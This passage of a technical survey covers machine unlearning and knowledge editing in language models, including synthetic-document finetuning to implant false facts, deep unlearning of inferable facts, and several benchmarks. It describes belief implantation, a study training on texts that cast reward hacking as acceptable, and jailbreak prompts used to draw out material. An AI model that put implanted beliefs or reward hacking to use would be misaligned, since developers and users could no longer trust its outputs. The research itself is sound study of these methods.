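Another approach, synthetic document finetuning, teaches a model a fact in much the way it learned its other facts. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them. For Pedro and Camila, these might include a wedding announcement, a letter from a neighbour and a form listing Pedro as next of kin. The standard version in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact.

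Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold beliefs implanted in this way. They asked whether the model

- uses the fact in related contexts, including rough estimates that depend on it only after several steps of reasoning
- keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own answer
- represents the fact internally much as it represents facts it really knows, according to simple classifiers that read its activations

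Prompting and methods that directly rewrite selected weights failed to implant facts deeply. Synthetic documents often succeeded, but facts that contradict basic world knowledge remained fragile, and classifiers could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. According to the appendix of *Believe It or Not*, the documents work best when they agree with one another and state the fact clearly, while realism and the apparent credibility of the source matter much less.

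Versions that need less compute seem to produce weaker beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training a model to believe whatever facts a prompt supplies. The training used 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the fact itself in the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model often abandoned the beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns.

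Training a model on many documents may not change how it behaves. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as compatible with good behaviour. They wanted to stop the model from becoming misaligned more broadly when it later learned to reward hack, but the training didn't work.

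Synthetic documents are a reasonable choice for a few important facts. They take too much compute for thousands of small corrections, where direct editing is most attractive.

### A checklist, from weakest to strongest evidence

For the edit from Xavier to Pedro, a developer could work through these checks in order. From the third check onwards, the developer should also run the same test on the unedited model, using facts it already gets right, to avoid blaming the edit for a weakness the model already had.

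1. "Pedro" is more likely than "Xavier" after "Camila's husband is".
2. The model predicts every word of the new answer under teacher forcing.
3. The model gives the new answer when it writes freely and decides for itself when to stop.
4. It also does so when the question has a different wording or follows other instructions, under a pass mark that the developer set in advance.
5. Its answers about Camila's birthplace, other people's husbands and unrelated subjects match its own answers from before the edit.
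6. It calls "Camila's husband is Pedro" true and "Camila's husband is Xavier" false, and handles "not" as well as it does for other facts.
7. It gives the right answers about the consequences on the developer's list, and its written reasoning relies on the new fact without disputing it.
8. It still does all this after further edits and when a user insists that Camila's husband is Xavier.

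## Removing a fact that other facts imply

If a developer removes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, anyone can still infer it from the facts that Camila is married and that her husband is Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough supporting facts that nobody can infer the removed fact from the rest.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "deep" in another sense. It calls forgetting superficial if the model loses only one wording of an answer, and deep if it loses every reasonable paraphrase. A model could forget an answer deeply in this sense and still know both the marriage and the father.

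### The minimal removal set

Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *R* the rules for inferring one fact from others, and *U* the facts that a method removes. Ω(*K*, *R*) is the deductive closure, which contains *K* and everything that follows from it under the rules. The method deeply unlearns a target *k* if

*k* is not in Ω(*K* without *U*, *R*)

*U* is a minimal removal set if it achieves this and no smaller part of it would.

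In Camila's family, *K* contains the six triples listed earlier. Assume two kinds of rules: each triple implies its inverse, and a husband who is someone's father makes his wife that person's parent. The target is (Camila, child, Wyatt). Its inverse, (Wyatt, mother, Camila), implies it, so the model has to lose that too. The marriage and the father together also imply it, so one of them has to go. Removing (Camila, husband, Xavier) alone isn't enough, because (Xavier, wife, Camila) brings it back. A minimal removal therefore takes four of the six triples, and there are two ways to do it:

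| Choice | Removed along with the target and its inverse | Still known |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the marriage | (Camila, husband, Xavier), (Xavier, wife, Camila) | Xavier is Wyatt's father, in both directions |
| Give up the father | (Wyatt, father, Xavier), (Xavier, child, Wyatt) | Camila and Xavier are married, in both directions |

Neither choice is more correct than the other. Both remove four triples, keep two and block the inference, and nothing else in the rules could distinguish them. A developer can still have good reasons to prefer one. For example, Xavier might mind if the fact that he has a son were removed from a model, or the marriage might already be widely reported. These reasons concern people's interests, which the triples and rules don't record.

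A minimal set of triples to remove is also not always the smallest one. If the model never learned the marriage from Xavier's side, which is quite possible given the reversal curse, giving up the marriage means removing three triples in total, while giving up the father still means removing four. Both sets are minimal because no triple in either could safely be kept.

### Recall and accuracy

Wu and colleagues score a removal with two numbers. They compare the removed facts *U* with whichever minimal set *U*\* it matches best:

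recall = facts in both *U* and *U*\* / facts in *U*\*

accuracy = facts outside *U*\* that the model still knows / all facts outside *U*\*

These are the scores for some possible removals in Camila's family:

| Removed triples | Recall | Accuracy | Can anyone still infer the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| The target and its inverse | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| The same, plus "husband" and "father" in one direction each | 75% | 50% | Yes |
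| The target and the marriage, both in both directions | 100% | 100% | No |
| All six | 100% | 0% | No |

In the third row, the method has removed four triples, but the inference still works because "wife" restores "husband" and Xavier's "child" restores "father". In general, any recall below 100% means that the target still follows from the remaining facts. If a set of removed facts blocks every inference, we can reduce it to a minimal set, so its recall must be 100%.

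### What EDU-RELAT found

EDU-RELAT, a dataset by Wu and colleagues, contains 700 facts about four generations of invented families, along with 48 rules. The test questions give both names and ask for the relation. For example, the answer to "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" is "Father". Identifying the relation is easier than naming a relative unaided, so the test may detect knowledge that an open question would miss.

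They chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 relations, and removed them one at a time from four models that had memorised the collection. They tried four methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the target answer less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
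- Who's Harry Potter (WHP) also trains such a copy, but uses it to lower the probability of the words the copy has come to favour.

The table shows average accuracy when the researchers pushed each method to a recall of at least 80%.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
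| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even the best result, 77%, means that the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 or so facts to remove one. A recall of 80% still leaves the target inferable, so complete removal would probably lose even more. Superficial removal does much less damage, since gradient ascent could delete the target alone with little loss of accuracy. Most of the extra damage was to related facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

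The task was hard because Wu and colleagues gave the methods only the target, without a list of supporting facts. Recall therefore measures whether a method's side effects happen to erase the right facts. To some extent they do. On Llama 2, gradient ascent reached an average recall of 75% while keeping accuracy at 80% or more. Erasing a fifth of the facts at random would probably do far worse.

The researchers also had to approximate recall, since finding the best-matching minimal set exactly can take too long. Their program lists every way to infer the target, picks one premise at random from each, repeats this for those premises, and then drops any that are unnecessary. Running it many times produced between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Some sets contain more than ten facts. If the program misses the set that a method matches best, the method's measured recall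 is too low.

### When a rule is wrong

The 2024 version of the paper prints ten rules for inferring that someone is somebody's child. Eight are reasonable as long as siblings share both parents. The other two say

(A, child, C) ∧ (B, wife, C) → (A, child, B)

(A, child, C) ∧ (B, husband, C) → (A, child, B)

In this notation, (B, wife, C) means that C is B's wife. If Camila's daughter Ana marries Luis, the first rule implies that Luis is Camila's child. The list also leaves out the rule that combines the husband and father relations, although the paper uses it as its main example and describes the list as complete. These may be misprints, in which case the published scores could be unaffected.

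If the program did use the printed rules, the missing rule would matter more, because the minimal set for "Camila's child is Wyatt" would shrink to the target and its inverse. A method that removed only those two triples would get 100% recall, even though someone could still infer the target from the facts about the marriage and the father.

A false rule tends to have the opposite effect. It adds invalid inferences, so the test may require removing irrelevant facts, or count a sound removal as incomplete. The two printed rules probably do this rarely. Luis counts as Camila's child only because Ana does, so removing the fact about Ana also removes the false conclusion. It would survive only if other facts also implied it, for example if Luis's brother had married Ana's sister.

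### Clues instead of rules

Many real inferences don't follow a strict rule. For example, someone who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions is probably but not necessarily the chief executive. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the rules with a measure of the model's confidence and a second model that acts as a judge.

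They took 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with over a million triples. Starting from the target's subject, a program asks the model about possible connecting facts, up to three links away, and the model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The program keeps a fact if the model says "Yes" and its uncertainty is at most 1 bit, where

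uncertainty = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

and the sum runs over the probabilities of the three answers. A model that gives "Yes" 90% and "Unknown" 10% has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the fact counts. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads only these facts and their uncertainties, and rates from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from them. The final score is the average of

(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before

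so a drop from 4 to 3 scores 0.25.

For most combinations of model and method, this score was at least 20% lower than a score based on the target alone. One method, SCRUB, trains the model to depart from its original answers on the targets and to match them elsewhere. When it changed all of Llama 3's weights, it scored 0.959 on the targets alone but 0.658 with the supporting facts, even though it also changed the model's answers on 85% of nearby facts. Methods that changed few nearby facts also left most of the supporting facts in place.

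One of the targets was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's answer about this was uncertain. It still retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from them. That doesn't strictly follow, since a company can own buildings by many architects. The fact would therefore count as forgotten under a test with strict rules, even though a reader who only needs a good guess could still infer it.

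The result depends on how confident a model has to be before a fact counts as known. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence, fewer supports qualified and unlearning looked more effective. The result also depends on the judge, whose ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 cases. The judge sometimes overlooked inferences that took several steps, and the students missed some inferences in sets of 50 to 100 facts. The two papers use "recall" in opposite directions. In Wei and colleagues' paper, it is the share of supporting facts that the model still has, so a low value is good.

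### Cutting the cheapest links

Both tests check a removal afterwards. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) choose the supporting facts in advance, then use existing methods to remove them along with the target.

Their program first searches for chains of facts that connect the target's subject and object. It asks the model about the subject, then about each entity in the answer, and so on. It also looks for entities the model doesn't mention, using the Jacobian lens, which reads likely words from the model's intermediate activations. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, adding these entities raised the number of usable chains for 100 targets from 828 to 1,376. A judge model discards chains that don't support the target, and the program drops facts that the model doesn't know confidently.

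The last step is a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the *Harry Potter* books are siblings, and that the model can infer this through either parent, with these invented weights:

| Chain | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur, their father | 0.95 | 0.70 |
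| Through Molly, their mother | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The program has to cut one link in each row. The total for cutting both of Ron's links is 1.85, and the total for cutting both of Ginny's is 1.50, the lowest of any option. Cutting Ginny's links would remove the facts about who her parents are from the model and leave the facts about Ron's parents.

The weights settle the kind of tie that the rules left open in Camila's family, based on the model's confidence in each fact. If the model is more confident about Camila's marriage than about who Wyatt's father is, the method removes the fact about his father, regardless of the family's preference. This makes sense for preserving the model's general knowledge, but the facts it removes will often be about the less famous person in the chain.

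Wang and colleagues tested this on facts from the seven *Harry Potter* books. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, which makes the test harder than average. Their main score, path disruption, counts a chain as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong or answers "Unknown". If the chain isn't broken, its score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 with a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep.

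| Facts in the forget set | Number | Path disruption | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing every support breaks almost all the chains, but it also changes four out of five answers about nearby facts. The cut avoids most of that damage but leaves many chains working. The cut did much better on Qwen3.5-27B, where path disruption was 0.883 and the model kept 0.891 of its answers about nearby facts. One likely reason is that a cut can only break chains that the search has found. The search found 1,376 usable chains on Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books, and 2,618 on Qwen, compared with 3,197.

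A high path disruption score doesn't necessarily mean that a removal went well, because a model that gets everything wrong also breaks every chain. Plain gradient ascent on all the supports in Gemma produced a perfect path disruption score of 1.000, but the model's scores on nearby facts and on a reasoning test both fell to zero. Path disruption also leaves out the target itself, so it doesn't show whether the model still answers the original question.

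### Why removing only the target can score 0.8

When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove only the targets from Qwen, it scored 0.799 when they changed all the weights and 0.109 when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Removing only the targets therefore seems to achieve most of deep unlearning when all the weights are changed, but not with LoRA.

This is partly because one wrong answer breaks a chain. If training has an independent 40% chance of disturbing each supporting fact, it breaks 64% of chains with two facts and 78% of chains with three. Side effects on supporting facts that nobody chose to remove can therefore produce a high score.

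But general damage to nearby facts isn't enough to explain it. Only 11.5% of Qwen's answers about nearby facts changed, and at that rate about 31% of three-fact chains would break. The supports must have been damaged more than other nearby facts. They resemble the targets more closely. Some targets are probably also supports for other targets, since all 100 come from the most densely connected part of the same fictional world. If "Ron and Ginny are siblings" and "Ron and Fred are siblings" are both on the list, removing them breaks one of the chains that imply "Fred and Ginny are siblings".

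LoRA changed the model less. It may have left the supports intact, or it may have failed to remove the targets properly, and we can't tell which from the published scores. The LoRA runs used only twice the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a larger increase. For three of the five methods, target-only removal with LoRA had a negative score, which means the model became, on balance, more confident in the supporting chains.

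The amount of training matters too. On Qwen, the minimum cut gives the model 236 examples to forget, compared with 100 for the targets alone. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set to 236 examples, gradient ascent's score rose from 0.799 to 0.871, compared with 0.926 for the cut. More than half of the cut's apparent advantage with this method therefore came from extra training. The rest seems to come from choosing the right facts, but the model also kept fewer of its nearby answers with the cut (0.745) than without it (0.857).

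Long lists of requests make the problem harder. On Qwen, the cut's path disruption, averaged over the five methods, fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search probably found fewer of the chains behind the additional targets.

### Asking the model to do the inferring

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests for leaks using facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday associations. For each fact to forget, it has direct questions, paraphrases, inverse questions and questions that combine several facts in two or three steps. Only the direct questions are used in training. The paper also introduces NEDS, a method that combines NPO with training that preserves up to ten neighbouring facts. These are the results for Wikidata facts in Llama 3 8B. In the first four rows, 1 means the model's answers no longer overlap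 with the right ones.

| Questions | Before unlearning | NPO | NEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.074 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Paraphrased | 0.106 | 0.595 | 1.000 |
| Inverse | 0.096 | 0.209 | 0.725 |
| Two or three steps | 0.112 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| Facts to keep (higher is better) | 0.728 | 0.938 | 0.698 |

After unlearning with NPO, inverse questions could still retrieve much of the knowledge. The perfect scores for NEDS don't show deep unlearning as Wu and colleagues define it, because NEDS deliberately keeps neighbouring facts, and some of these may be supports. If so, the model can fail every question about Wyatt's mother and still tell a user who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, which lets the user infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

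These scores also need a baseline. A second model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.582 on the multi-step questions before any removal, because it often got them wrong.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six forms of reasoning, such as following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives, or working backwards from a consequence that turned out to be false. After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B lost 72% of its original accuracy on direct questions, 61% on chains and only 27% on questions that require working backwards. With another method, PALU, the order changed, and losses ranged from 21% on direct questions to 79% on elimination. A developer therefore can't assume that one form of question is always the hardest and test only that one.

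Questions like these can also test for a less specific fact than the target. One asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, after the model was supposed to forget that the country was France. A model could infer "Europe" from the name alone. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the person who requested the removal also wanted the continent removed.

A model can also retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), researchers trained models to reply that they had forgotten whatever a prompt told them to forget, but the models' internal states still pointed to the real answer until the last layer. The format of a test can also make retained knowledge hard to detect. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that models with the same multiple-choice score after unlearning could differ significantly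 when they answered in their own words. Wang and colleagues based their path scores on multiple-choice questions, and Wei and colleagues also gave the model a fixed set of answers, so it would be sensible to repeat both tests with open questions.

### Was the fact ever the model's to forget?

One could reasonably object that there is little reason to make a model forget a fact that anyone could infer. If a public register lists both Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father, a stranger can connect them without a language model. Making the model forget the marriage would protect Camila very little, and everyone else who asks about Xavier would get a worse answer.

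The classical definition of unlearning, which takes a retrained model as its standard, supports this view. Suppose a developer deleted every document that says Wyatt is Camila's child and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still learn about the marriage and the father from other documents. This would be exact unlearning, but the model would fail the test for deep unlearning. Graded tests make the objection stronger, because almost any fact about a person makes some other fact a little more likely, so it is hard to say where the removal should stop.

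The objection fails if the supporting facts are also private. If the only source for Wyatt's father is the leaked file that Camila is complaining about, a stranger without the model lacks a premise needed to infer the removed fact. Someone with the model can get that premise from it, and may get the conclusion too by asking. We can't use EDU-RELAT to estimate how often this happens with real requests, because its families are invented and nobody could look them up elsewhere.

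Before choosing what to remove, the developer should find out where else an outsider could learn each supporting fact. If both facts are public, removing either gains little, and the developer should tell Camila that people will still be able to work out the answer. If only one is public, the developer should choose the minimal set that removes the private one. For example, if the marriage is public but the father's identity is private, the developer should remove the fact about the father in both directions, along with the target and its inverse, and keep the marriage.

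## Removing everything about a person, book or field

If someone asks a developer to make a model forget them entirely, nobody can list every fact the request covers. The same is true of a request to forget Harry Potter or hazardous biology. Unlearning methods train on examples, so someone has to choose which examples represent the request. These are called the forget set. The model may keep whatever the forget set leaves out, so in practice whoever chooses it decides what counts as knowledge about the person, book or field.

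### From a name to a forget set

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) use "target set" for all of a model's knowledge about an entity and "forget set" for the examples the developer trains on. To build a forget set from a person's name, they have the model write questions about the person, answer them and check its own answers repeatedly. They keep only the question-answer pairs that consistently pass this check.

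Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, also start from a name. They question the model about the person many times, note which items keep coming up, and ask about those too. They then turn the links between items into questions, such as "Which artist released 'Blank Space' in 2014?", where the model should forget the answer, Taylor Swift. With this method, people don't have to upload the private details they want removed, and the developer can more easily spot a request that covers someone else's data.

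*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* instead takes facts from Wikidata that are one link away from the entity. For Camila, that would include her husband but not his job. A private person like her probably has no Wikidata entry.

The source of the examples matters a lot. Li and colleagues ran NPO, one of the methods from the deep unlearning experiments, with four forget sets about real celebrities. Scores range from 0 to 1.

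| Forget set | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Questions about related subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| RWKU, written by GPT-4 from Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ELUDe, also made with outside data | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DirectQA, made without outside data | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE, Li and colleagues' own set | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The method removed nothing with DirectQA. With the two sets that removed the most, the model lost roughly 8 points on related subjects for every 10 it lost on the person.

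The form of the training examples also affects what a model forgets. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Mistral 7B was trained to forget certain people. After training on triples alone, it could still name them from descriptions in 80% of cases, but could give their attributes in only 24%. Training on descriptive sentences alone reduced both figures to zero, but accuracy about other people fell to 17% for names and 33% for attributes. Training on both forms also reduced both figures to zero, and the model kept 70% of its knowledge of other people's names and 84% of its knowledge of their attributes.

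### What four benchmarks count as forgotten

Researchers mostly compare methods on a few shared benchmarks. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. They found that 82% tested a forget set against a retain set, and that TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The table compares these two with RWKU and MUSE.

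| Benchmark | One item | What counts as forgotten | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | An invented author with 20 questions and answers | The model answers much like one that never saw the author | Other invented authors, real authors and world facts |
| RWKU | A real celebrity | The model fails questions about the person, including adversarial ones | Related subjects and general abilities |
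| MUSE | A body of text, such as the *Harry Potter* books or news articles | The model doesn't reproduce the text, answer questions about it or show signs of having trained on it | Performance on other text |
| WMDP | A hazardous field, such as biological weapons | The model does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions | Results on general exams, including college biology and virology |

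Researchers disagree on which unit TOFU uses. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of removing whole people, while *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the removal of single statements. Both descriptions fit because the 20 questions about each of TOFU's invented authors cover everything there is to know about that person, and no such complete list exists for a real author.

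TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and one never trained on data about the author. A high value means the comparison showed no clear difference, but with only 20 questions per author, this is weak evidence that the models don't differ.

### A model that never saw the documents

The classical standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the documents to be forgotten, but that model can still learn the same facts from other documents. If only the *Harry Potter* books are removed, for example, it can still learn who Harry's friends are from reviews.

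Xu and colleagues found that a model retrained without the books still scored 28.9 on questions about their content, through guesses or knowledge from elsewhere. The retraining standard therefore doesn't require total ignorance. They also tried five unlearning methods with three forget sets each. All 15 resulting models scored between 0 and 15.3 on these questions, below the retrained model, so by this standard they had lost too much. On material they should have kept, they scored at most 20.8, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

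All 15 also failed a membership inference test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a text. A model can therefore fail every question about a book and still show signs of having been trained on it. Xu and colleagues nevertheless mark the lowest question scores as the best, which makes sense only if the aim is to remove the information, wherever it came from.

Savelli and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. They invented 1,000 actors and directors, with 20 facts each, and trained small Llama models on them. When asked for the birth date of one invented person, Monica Hughes, the retrained model gave a wrong date, while a model trained to decline such questions replied that it wasn't well-versed in the subject. They point out that this reply reveals whom the model was trained to forget, because it declines only for those people. After the refusal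 training, the 1-billion-weight model's answers had almost no overlap with the right ones, but a membership inference attack still scored 0.91, compared with 0.50 for the retrained model.

They also compared removing whole people with removing only some facts about each person. The table shows how closely the 1-billion-weight model's answers matched the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. KL minimization is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers about retained facts.

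| Model | Whole people: removed facts | Whole people: retained facts | Some facts: removed facts | Some facts: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Retrained | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| KL minimization | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Training to decline | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

Gradient ascent damaged everything. The other two methods had much more trouble removing some facts about a person than removing all of them. One likely reason is that the person's name is enough to identify what to suppress when every fact must be removed, but not when half should stay. Camila's request to forget her address could therefore be harder to carry out than her request to forget her altogether.

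### Removing a person or removing twenty questions

Ma and colleagues used TOFU's authors to test whether methods remove a person or only the listed questions. They ran each method on Llama 2 7B twice, once with the author's 20 original questions and once with 20 that the model had written itself. Both times, they tested it on the original 20. These are the results for NPO combined with training on retained facts:

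| Measure | Before unlearning | Original questions | Self-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Picks the right answer from several | 66% | 32% | 53% |
| Forget quality | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The models kept most of the knowledge that the self-written questions didn't cover. When Ma and colleagues replaced some of these questions with original ones, forgetting improved for most methods. Longer lists of self-written questions also improved forgetting, but usually reduced the model's general ability.

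Forgetting does sometimes spread beyond the listed facts. In the concept unlearning experiments, the triples that Mistral generated covered only 38% of its knowledge about the targets, yet after training on both triples and sentences, it failed every question about them. It may just have stopped responding to the targets' names.

Ma and colleagues also found that information about people is easier to remove if the model learned it through fine-tuning than if it learned it during its original training. Tests on invented authors therefore probably make removal look easier than it is for real authors.

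### Benchmarks that mislead in both directions

Thaker and colleagues tested unlearned models with plain-English questions that an ordinary user might ask about the benchmark's subject. Even small changes to the benchmarks brought out supposedly removed information, or revealed much more damage to knowledge the models were meant to keep than the original scores showed.

Questions that involve both the forget set and the retain set caused particular trouble. For example, a tester could ask for the name of Camila's husband and the capital of Canada in the same prompt. A method that blocks every prompt containing her name would also block the question about the capital, and a benchmark with the two questions in separate prompts wouldn't reveal this.

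A benchmark can also understate how well a removal worked. If some retain questions depend on the removed knowledge, a thorough removal should lower the retain score, and a researcher who mistakes the drop for damage will prefer a less thorough method. Thaker and colleagues add that many benchmarks have no separate development questions, so researchers may fit their methods to the test. WMDP's makers warned that relying on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but several papers have done so.

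### Single statements and whole domains

Xu and colleagues try to define the intended scope formally. Let *D* be the training text, and let *φ* be a function that assigns each passage to a domain, such as *Harry Potter* or biosecurity. Then

real forget set = {*x* in *D* : *φ*(*x*) = the chosen domain}

ideal forget set = real forget set ∪ {*x*′ not in *D* : *x*′ is equivalent to some *x* in the real forget set}

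For a single statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", the real forget set contains only that statement as it appears in the training text. The ideal set also contains other ways of saying it, so it goes beyond the retraining standard.

The formulas rely on *φ* for the hardest decision, which is whether a text belongs to the domain. For example, a biography of J. K. Rowling is partly about *Harry Potter*, and someone still has to decide whether to include it. Xu and colleagues also count logical consequences as equivalents, but for single statements their program, BiForget, only rewords the original and doesn't look for other facts from which someone could infer it.

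For a whole domain, BiForget has the model list concepts or characters and write about each. It also uses jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safeguards, to draw out material that ordinary requests miss. The *Harry Potter* set it produced was half the size of the books.

On WMDP, BiForget's forget set, which the model writes itself, worked better for the field the model knew more about. Llama 3 8B initially answered 71.1% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text, its accuracy fell to 26.5% with BiForget's set and 28.4% with the official one, where guessing gives 25%. On cybersecurity, the model started at only 47.2%, and the official set worked better, lowering accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 28.6% for BiForget's.

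For TOFU's single statements, rewording raised forget quality from 0.08 to 0.92 with one method but only from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU.

### How the damage falls off with distance

Someone who removes knowledge of hazardous biology from a model presumably wants to preserve its knowledge of flu vaccines. A test with one forget set and one general exam can't show how far the damage spreads into related topics like this.

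Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure the change at each distance from the target:

ripple effect at distance *x* = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance *x*

Sorting WMDP's 1,273 biology questions by topic gave 584 topics. The 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic were then ranked by similarity, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five multiple-choice questions for each article. For the influenza B virus, the first ten or so articles are about other flu viruses. Rhinovirus comes somewhere between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity comes between 250 and 500, and articles beyond 500 are mostly unrelated. The ranking sometimes includes articles about a different meaning of a word, so the articles ranked for Agent Orange, the herbicide, include one about an album.

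Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the field, accuracy recovered smoothly. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, caused steep losses at every distance. So did TAR, which is meant to make the removal hard to undo. The losses reported in earlier tests of the same methods on a general exam were minimal.

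RMU's accuracy near the target fell steadily as training went on, whereas ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered. ELM's curve looked nearly the same on four model families, so the pattern may depend more on the method than on the model, although only ELM was tested on all four.

Models also lost much more accuracy on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Some of the gap could arise because experts wrote the WMDP questions, while a language model wrote the new ones from encyclopedia articles. The right answer is also B or C for 82% of the new questions. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would still score 44% on them, so the drop in accuracy may understate some losses of knowledge.

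The curves don't show how much loss is acceptable. A drop in performance on anthrax vaccines could be damage or part of the intended removal, depending on what the requester wanted removed.

### Harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge

Distance doesn't help when the harmful and harmless uses concern the same subject. An explanation of how phishing works can help a criminal write a convincing email or an office worker recognise one.

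Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts on 68 such concepts, including cybersecurity, disinformation and encryption. They trained models on both halves of each pair, then used four methods to remove the harmful half. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 1, and the main score is

separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

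| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent would have ranked first among the four unlearning methods on a benchmark that measured only harmfulness, but it made the model nearly useless on the same subjects. RMU did best of the four but achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful texts. Its score was higher on larger Qwen models, rising from 0.26 with 3 billion weights to 0.53 with 32 billion.

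The model had more effect than the method on which concepts could be separated. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four on Llama.

The harmful and harmless texts came from different models, so an unlearned model might tell them apart by style. The collection also leaves out extreme subjects such as bioterrorism. Ordinary refusal training beat every unlearning method here, but Kale and Harris didn't test whether it removed the model's ability to do harm or only stopped the model from using it.

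### Losing knowledge or hiding it

Some methods hide a fact by teaching the model wrong answers. If a developer trains a model on stories in which Camila's husband is Pedro, Diego or Luis, the model may stop naming her actual husband, Xavier, but still pick him from a list.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this obfuscation. They count a fact as lost only if the model is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, using the formula from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* but with natural logarithms. With five options, entropy is zero if the model gives one option all the probability and 1.61 if it gives all five the same probability.

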